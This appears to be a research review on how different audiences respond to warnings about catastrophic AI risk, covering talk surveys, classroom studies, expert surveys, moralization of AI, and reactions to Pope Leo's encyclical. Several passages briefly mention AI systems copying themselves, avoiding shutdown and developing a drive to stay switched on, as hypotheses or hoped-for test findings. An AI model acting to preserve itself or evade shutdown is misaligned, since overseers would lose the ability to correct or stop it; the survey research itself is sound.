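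Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if AI companies went largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% if each range counts as its midpoint. This overstates the typical change, because a median can jump by a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answers. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

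Attendees also said how much they had heard about the subject before that day:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The experts' fall comes from two people, so it could easily be chance.

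The obvious explanation is that the arguments were new to the first group, while people who knew the subject well had already taken them into account, but this is uncertain because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People whose minds had just changed might have decided that they had known little beforehand, while hearing nothing surprising might have made others feel like experts. Asking before the event would have prevented this.

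The attendees were far from typical. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Of the 89 attendees, 93% already agreed with the 2023 statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. This left little room for the talk to show an effect on that question, and 96% agreed afterward.

Another 40 people completed only the first survey. Some may have left because they were unimpressed. If all 40 had kept their original answers, the average rise would have been about four points instead of six.

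The study also had no control group, so the surveys can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of social pressure or of thinking about the question for an hour. A second audience that heard about something else could have served as a control, as readers of the simulation essay did for Alexander. Soares, one of the study's two authors, was also evaluating his own talk, and he is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI.

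Still, Kestin's objections did not have the effect that written counterarguments had in the AI Impacts polls. Soares was there to answer them, and objections may weaken an argument less when the speaker can reply than when a written piece ends with them. The two audiences differed so much, however, that this is only a guess worth testing.

### Students

No published classroom study appears to have compared teaching AI risk as a matter of values with teaching it as a set of findings. The closest studies suggest that students' reactions depend on what they do in class.

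In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), students worked through questionnaires that organizations use to look for possible harms from an AI system. Their average concern about the technology rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5, and their excitement fell slightly. Of the 19 students whose concern rating changed, 15 became more concerned. The students also placed more responsibility on machine learning experts.

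Classes that taught students to use AI had the opposite effect. *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023) describes a pilot workshop, designed partly to reduce teenagers' fear of AI, in which guided practice with ChatGPT did reduce it. In *SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (2025), students who had been very pessimistic about their careers ended the course with more moderate views. Some had decided to look for work that AI would affect less.

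These results are compatible because students who are asked to look for harms find harms, and students who watch a chatbot make mistakes learn that it has limits. A teacher could make either class more or less worried without mentioning right and wrong. The second kind of lesson may become less reassuring as the tools improve.

In *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), the 98 students who had taken a computer science class on AI agreed with the 2023 statement more than the 175 who had not. They also expected AI to overtake humans sooner. But students choose their classes, so these 98 may have taken AI seriously before they enrolled.

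### Eight weeks of discussion

People with settled views hardly changed them even after a much longer exchange. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, debating and making forecasts. The 11 skeptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, and the 11 concerned participants were experts in the field. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

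At the start, the median skeptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the debate. The two sides understood each other, since each could summarize the other's case well.

The skeptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, which make up most written arguments that AI could cause extinction. They said that real demonstrations would move them more, such as outside testers finding that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. This gives limited support to using an evidence frame for such an audience, because the institute estimated that learning the answer to one of the best questions it could find about events before 2030 would narrow the gap between the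 groups by only about 5%.

For both groups, seeing their own peers change their minds would be one of the most informative developments. A skeptic may learn more from another skeptic's conversion than from anything a campaigner says. But the institute recruited these people because they disagreed, so they were probably harder to persuade than most people.

### What puts AI researchers off

AI researchers can judge technical warnings better than most people, but for years many did not want to hear them. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compares the old attitude to the suspicion people feel toward someone trying to convert them to a religion. Researchers who felt this way treated the warnings as coming from someone committed to a cause.

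Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, similarly reports that academics took him less seriously when he began with extinction and were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of understanding what happens inside a model. He also had more success explaining the problem than trying to convince people, though even those who agreed with him rarely changed what they worked on. This is one advocate's recollection, and he changed the subject as well as the tone, so tone alone may not explain the reactions.

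In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) tested eight readings and talks on 28 machine learning researchers. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field to philosophical ones. Their recurring criticisms included that the material was speculative, dwelt on fears or lacked empirical evidence.

Those preferences fit an evidence frame, but the best-liked pieces also tended to make milder claims about extinction, so researchers may have liked them because the claims were easier to accept. Gates and Burns measured how informative people found each piece and how much they liked and agreed with it, but not whether it changed their view of the risk.

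### Two views of AI among experts

A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), did ask for opinions before and after a reading. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth worked on AI safety.

Field found that AI experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted more caution.

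Members of the first cluster were less familiar with ideas from safety research. One such idea is "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another is "scalable oversight", meaning methods of supervising systems that become more capable than people. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

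Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Judging by the published averages, only seven safety researchers answered the questions about beliefs. They agreed much less than everyone else that the risks are overstated (1.57 out of 5, against 3.27 for academics) and knew the concepts better, so they could account for much of this small correlation. The cause could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about safety.

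Respondents were more willing to say that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks than to accept how those risks are described. Seventy-seven percent agreed that researchers should be concerned, but 43% thought the risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Support for "taking the risk seriously" is therefore a poor guide to how large people think the risk is, among experts as much as among the public.

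### Four readings for experts

Respondents to Field's survey also read one of four passages. In one, the computer scientist Stuart Russell briefly argued for worrying about whether AI will do what people want. In another, Bill Joy warned about dangerous technologies in general. In a third, Leopold Aschenbrenner described a dramatic near future. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, did not mention extinction and served as a baseline.

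Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages did not differ clearly in their effects. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing. Field noticed that they tended to favor pieces backed by an expert over alarming scenarios and journalism, but this tendency was not statistically significant either.

Only 87 people continued past the readings, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, Field had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, around 0.8 standard deviations. The result therefore doesn't show that experts' views can't be changed, or that tone makes no difference to them. The passages differed in author, subject and argument as well as tone.

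Russell's modest success and the failure of the expert opinion argument in the AI Impacts polls need not conflict. Field's respondents read an expert's reasoning, whereas the AI Impacts participants read that experts were worried. A specialist can check the reasoning, and some of Field's respondents did and were unimpressed. One found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others objected to predictions that simply extended a trend on a graph. These complaints were about poor support for a forecast, so a calmer tone would not have answered them.

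### What commentators disagree about

If experts disagreed mainly about values, more evidence would not bring them together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied nearly eight years of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast to find the source of the disagreement. They used several language models to break each guest's opinion about AI into premises, including unstated ones. The models then paired optimists with pessimists and identified where their reasoning conflicted.

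For existential risk, the models found 7,526 pairs of arguments whose conclusions could not both be true. The table compares what the guests talked about with what they disagreed about. It counts only root disagreements, those that would remain if the two sides settled all the others:

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
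| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causes and forecasts together account for two-thirds of the root disagreements, values for about a ninth, and definitions for the rest. Koçak and colleagues note that the eight-week debate among forecasters and experts led to much the same conclusion.

Values may matter more when people talk about AI companions. On that topic, values made up 33.4% of disagreements and 25.6% of premises, though the gap could be due to chance. One guest said that chatbots make people less lonely. Another did not dispute this but thought real human contact was better, a disagreement that more measurements of loneliness would not settle.

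Podcast guests are not the general public, and language models may misread the value premises that guests left unstated, which were more than 40% of the total and had to be inferred. The method may also miss disputes that have not come up yet. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 5% could still disagree about whether anyone has the right to take that chance, but guests still arguing over the number may never reach that question.

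The guests included Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superhuman AI permanently. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Telling LeCun that it is wrong to gamble with other people's lives would not answer him, because he doesn't believe that AI companies are taking a gamble of that size.

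## People who already see AI as a moral question

LeCun's opinion of AI depends on what he expects it to do, so a serious enough incident could in principle change his mind. Other people think some uses of AI are wrong and say that no result would persuade them otherwise. A moral frame may suit them better than a list of findings.

The main study of these people is *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and several colleagues first posted in 2025 and later expanded. They first analyzed moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024, comparing AI with vaccines and genetically modified organisms (GMOs), two technologies that have long attracted moral opposition. AI ranked above both in moral language, although the researchers call the levels comparable.

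Moral language about AI surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. The sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, months before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so the statement can't have caused it.

Headlines are only an indirect guide to public opinion. A headline like "Artists call AI theft" contains moral language even if readers disagree with the artists. Many of the vaccine headlines were probably about trials, supplies and appointments during the pandemic, which could make vaccines look like less of a moral issue than they were.

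### Opponents who say nothing would change their minds

The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and companions. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright. Most of these opponents showed consequence insensitivity, saying their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. Most also showed quantity insensitivity, which means objecting to a little of something as much as to a lot, and universalism, which means thinking it wrong everywhere, even where people accept it.

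If "most" means just over half, at least 3% of the public oppose the least unpopular use and say that nothing would change their minds. For the most unpopular use, the figure is at least 22%. Michael Inzlicht, another of the researchers, calls these people a minority "despite how loud they are" in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026).

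The pattern may not hold for every use of AI. In an early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal AI, but not for the fourth use, which was apparently chatbots. Many people have tried a chatbot, so they may be more likely to judge it by its results.

### Predicting one's own reaction

These surveys measure consequence insensitivity by self-report. *Moral opposition to genetically engineered food in the United States* also relies on self-reports, from 1,599 people in France, Germany and the United States. In each country, between 81% and 93% of opponents said that genetically engineered food should be illegal whatever its risks and benefits. Those who said this were less willing to eat it and more in favor of restricting it than other opponents, so their answers reflect a real difference in attitude.

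But people may be poor judges of how they would respond to evidence they have never seen. Someone who says she would oppose AI companions even if they proved beneficial may mean it. She may also doubt that anyone could prove they are beneficial, and so be answering about AI companions as she imagines them. Or she may just want to say that she feels strongly. Good evidence would fail to move her only in the first case.

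Researchers could ask people whether evidence would change their view, then test their answers by showing all of them the same real results. If those who said "no" changed their views as much as everyone else, the question would measure how strongly people feel rather than how they respond to facts. Practical arguments did change people's views in the studies of hiring algorithms, but those people started with only moderate moral convictions.

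The best evidence that the answers predict behavior comes from a later grading exercise in which using AI would benefit participants. The researchers invited earlier participants back for it, some after 75 days and others after 573. People used AI 42% less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moralization. If a person with an average score used AI for ten assignments, someone one standard deviation higher would use it for about six.

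People who moralize AI give up something to avoid it, which suggests their objections are sincere. But the researchers could not assign people to moralize AI, so other differences may explain the avoidance, such as less practice with AI or less trust in its grading. People can also refuse to use a tool without ignoring evidence about it, just as a vegetarian can refuse meat and still believe a study that finds it nutritious.

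### One attitude or several

The researchers also asked whether people object to each use of AI separately. A statistical model with a single factor, a general tendency to moralize AI, fit the answers best. People who thought AI art was wrong also tended to object to AI companions and AI legal tools, although these uses have different risks and benefits.

Opponents typically gave practical reasons for their opposition. The researchers suspect that the moral reaction comes first and that people find reasons for it afterward. If so, answering a practical objection will often achieve little, because it was not what made the person object. But a single factor would also appear if some people simply distrusted AI companies or thought AI unreliable at everything. Both are practical views, so the practical reasons people gave may have been their real ones.

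In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to each judge 12 uses of AI, drawn from a list of 100 that ranged from romance with a robot to criminal sentencing. Participants ticked whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was. Together, the five qualities predicted very accurately which uses the public would accept.

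The two results can both be true because one concerns differences between people and the other concerns differences between uses of AI. A single general attitude may explain why Anna objects to AI more than Ben does, while the five qualities explain why both object more to an AI judge than to an AI calendar. The gap between 6% and 44% opposition suggests that people distinguish between uses.

Risk and benefit are two of the five qualities, so many people's moral judgments may depend partly on consequences. But participants themselves selected the qualities, and some may have called a use of AI risky because they already disliked it.

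### From AI art to extinction

None of the uses in the moralization study is a catastrophic risk. Someone who objects to AI art is judging something people do now, and the study doesn't show whether that person will also accept a prediction that AI may later cause extinction.

The two positions even conflict somewhat. Warnings of extinction depend on consequences more than almost any other argument does, and they lose their force if the danger turns out to be small. Someone who opposes AI art regardless of its consequences would still object to it. She might sign a petition for a pause without believing the forecast behind it, because she would welcome less AI anyway. She might also reject a law that let companies sell AI agents that had passed inspection, since inspection would not answer her objection.

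The study is also more informative about opponents than about the people a campaigner most needs to persuade. For each use of AI, at least 56% of participants did not oppose it outright. These participants did not start with a moral conviction, though a moral warning might lead some of them to form one, as moral arguments about hiring algorithms did.

### Conservatives and perceived risk

*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) reports five online studies in which conservatives trusted AI less than liberals did, mainly because they thought it was riskier. Political conservatives might therefore seem a natural audience for warnings about AI.

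In the first study, 400 Americans reported how comfortable they would be relying on AI. People one standard deviation more socially conservative were 0.13 standard deviations less comfortable with AI that diagnoses disease and 0.19 less comfortable with driverless cars. Perceived risk statistically accounted for most of this link. In the second study, 417 people rated their trust in AI for 27 tasks. More conservative participants trusted AI less for tasks with serious consequences, such as flying a plane, but not for tasks such as recommending music. In the third study, with 502 people, more conservative participants saw more risk in AI driving a car, but not in AI choosing songs.

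These differences are small. In the first study, conservatism alone accounted for 1% to 4% of the variation in comfort with AI. Castelo and Ward point out that they only measured conservatism and perceived risk, so they can't be sure one causes the other. Conservatives may have distrusted the companies behind AI, which many of them consider hostile to their views.

The last two studies tested moral reframing. Castelo and Ward wanted to make conservatives more accepting of AI in healthcare, which is the opposite of a warning's purpose. In one text, they argued from fairness, saying that AI would give people more equal access to good care. In the other, they appealed to values that psychologists associate with conservatives. In the fourth study, they appealed to purity by saying that AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people. In the fifth, they added tradition and loyalty,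 describing innovation as the American way and healthy citizens as a patriotic duty.

The table shows average support for using AI in healthcare. Higher numbers mean more support.

| Study | Readers | Conservative values | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Liberals | 7.07 | 7.90 |
| 4 | Conservatives | 6.76 | 6.51 |
| 5 | Conservatives | 6.23 | 6.26 |

Reframing did not work on conservatives. In the fifth study, its effect was 0.01 standard deviations in the wrong direction, and neither that study nor the fourth found any change in how risky conservatives thought AI was. The fifth study had 188 usable participants, enough to rule out a large effect but not one of a quarter of a standard deviation. The fourth had only about 54 conservatives and could have missed even a moderate effect.

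Liberals did react, with support almost half a standard deviation lower after the purity text than after the fairness text. Castelo and Ward conclude that the purity text lowered liberals' support, but nobody read a neutral text, so the fairness text may have raised it instead.

Moral warnings may still work with conservatives. The texts were meant to persuade people who saw AI as risky to welcome it, while a warning would encourage them to act on a worry they already had. Reframing might work better for warnings, or conservatives might not need it. Castelo and Ward also suggest that the texts would have been more effective coming from a trusted conservative than from university researchers. The messenger may also help explain why conservatives in the Engagious focus groups did not find the executives' warnings convincing.

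Party differences in 2026 look unlike those of 2021. In a YouGov poll of 1,604 US citizens from late May and early June (*Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more*, 2026), 46% of Republicans expected AI to affect their own lives for the better and 28% for the worse, while Democrats and independents leaned toward the worse. But 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. Not all Republicans are conservatives, and expecting AI to improve one's own life is different from trusting a driverless car, but campaigners can no longer assume that the right is more worried than the left.

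### Religious audiences

In two surveys reported in *God or the Machine?* (2026), people who were more religious had more negative attitudes toward AI. The first survey measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. The second asked 411 religious Americans how much of a threat they considered AI.

The American survey also examined three possible reasons for the link: how progressive people's moral views were, whether they believed God created humans in his own image, and how much they disliked the idea of humans "playing God". The researchers think social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature may help explain it. All the Americans surveyed were religious, so their survey compares more devout believers with less devout ones.

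Neither survey tested a message. If the objection to playing God is part of the reason, a warning that people should not create minds they can't control might appeal to religious listeners in a way that test results would not. But religious people also differ from nonreligious people in age, education and politics, and any of these could affect their views on AI.

### Pope Leo's encyclical

The most prominent moral warning about AI so far is Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on Catholic teaching released on May 25, 2026. He compared the race to build AI to the Tower of Babel. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he warned that AI could concentrate power, weaken truth and turn people into data points. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) likens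 the letter to what Pope Francis did for climate change a decade earlier.

The pope has no special knowledge of how AI works, so his credibility has a different basis from an AI researcher's. He has no AI company to promote, and an essay from the Social Science Research Council attributes part of the letter's force to the church's independence, since the church "answers to neither shareholders nor states". People also expect a pope to talk about right and wrong. In the 2012 experiment on climate scientists, persuasive messages did better with people who expected persuasion. By the same logic, a moral frame should hurt a pope's credibility less than a scientist's.

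The letter was popular online, including among people outside the church. AP's *‘Love my woke pope’* (2026) takes its title from a post whose writer added "I'm not even Catholic". A comedian from Boston told the agency that people had been looking for a response to AI. Reactions like these show that some people liked the message, but not how many did or whether it changed anyone's mind.

Many Americans already shared the pope's concerns. In a survey taken May 14 to 18, the week before his letter came out, 69% of US adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). Asked to choose between two statements, 64% said AI would undermine people's sense of purpose and 36% said it would help people find more purpose. People may have applauded the pope because they already agreed with him.

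### Agreeing with the pope without knowing it

The YouGov poll comes closest to measuring the letter's reception. It began four days after the letter's release and included two statements adapted from it. In the full results (The Economist/YouGov, 2026), 83% agreed that AI does not feel joy or pain and does not know "from within" what things like love and work mean. Sixty-one percent agreed that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering as long as they do not abandon their capacity for relationship and love.

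The pollsters did not tell respondents where the statements came from. *Poll*, Scanlon's report for the Catholic agency OSV News, nevertheless describes these people as agreeing with Pope Leo, and quotes a longer version of the first statement than the survey used. The results measure the appeal of his ideas without his name, so they can't show whether his moral authority adds to that appeal.

People who liked the pope and people who disliked him agreed with the statements at similar rates. YouGov takes this to mean that his ideas about AI are less polarizing than other aspects of his papacy. That is reasonable for these two ideas, but neither is much of a warning. The first describes what AI lacks, and the second is a conditional approval of AI. The first could weaken a warning of extinction, since the FrameWorks Institute found that telling people AI isn't conscious reassured those who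 feared a takeover.

The same poll included a real warning from Yudkowsky, also without his name, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. Only 22% agreed, while 50% disagreed and the rest were unsure. Far more Americans had agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction, which did not claim that everyone would die.

Naming the pope in a message could help or hurt it, depending on the audience. In the YouGov poll, 55% of Americans had a favorable opinion of him and 23% had an unfavorable one. Catholics like him more, but Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) found that the share of Catholic Republicans with an unfavorable view had risen from 6% in August 2025 to 22%. Pew began interviewing the day after the letter came out, so the pope's public quarrel with President Trump over the war in Iran is a more likely cause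 of the rise than anything he wrote about AI.

An experiment could measure the effect of the pope's name by showing people the same warning attributed to the pope, an AI scientist or no one. It would need to ask separately whether they believed the warning and whether they accepted its advice. The pope's name might increase acceptance of the advice more than belief in the warning.

### What each group might make of a moral warning

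None of these studies gave people a moral warning about catastrophic AI risk, so any advice about these groups has to be inferred.

People who already think AI is morally wrong should respond well to a moral frame. It probably won't strengthen their opposition much, but it might get them to act, since a cause's supporters are the people most likely to sign its petitions. They may stop supporting a campaigner who accepts a compromise, such as allowing AI agents that pass inspection.

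For conservatives, who delivers a moral warning may matter more than which moral values it appeals to. The warning should do best when it comes from someone they trust and concerns a serious use of AI, such as in weapons or hospitals. Appeals to purity or patriotism have no proven advantage with conservatives on AI, and could alienate some liberals in a mixed audience at a public meeting.

Religious listeners may welcome the argument that some things are not for humans to make, especially from clergy. The same argument could sound calculated from a nonreligious AI researcher, who might do better to present her test results and let a pastor interpret them. Nonreligious listeners may find the idea of playing God irrelevant, though the online response to the encyclical suggests that some of them don't mind hearing a moral warning from a pope.

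Catholic Republicans who dislike Pope Leo could be the hardest to predict. Their faith may make them uneasy about AI, but they may also see a warning attributed to him as part of his quarrel with Trump. A parish priest could be a better messenger for them than the pope.
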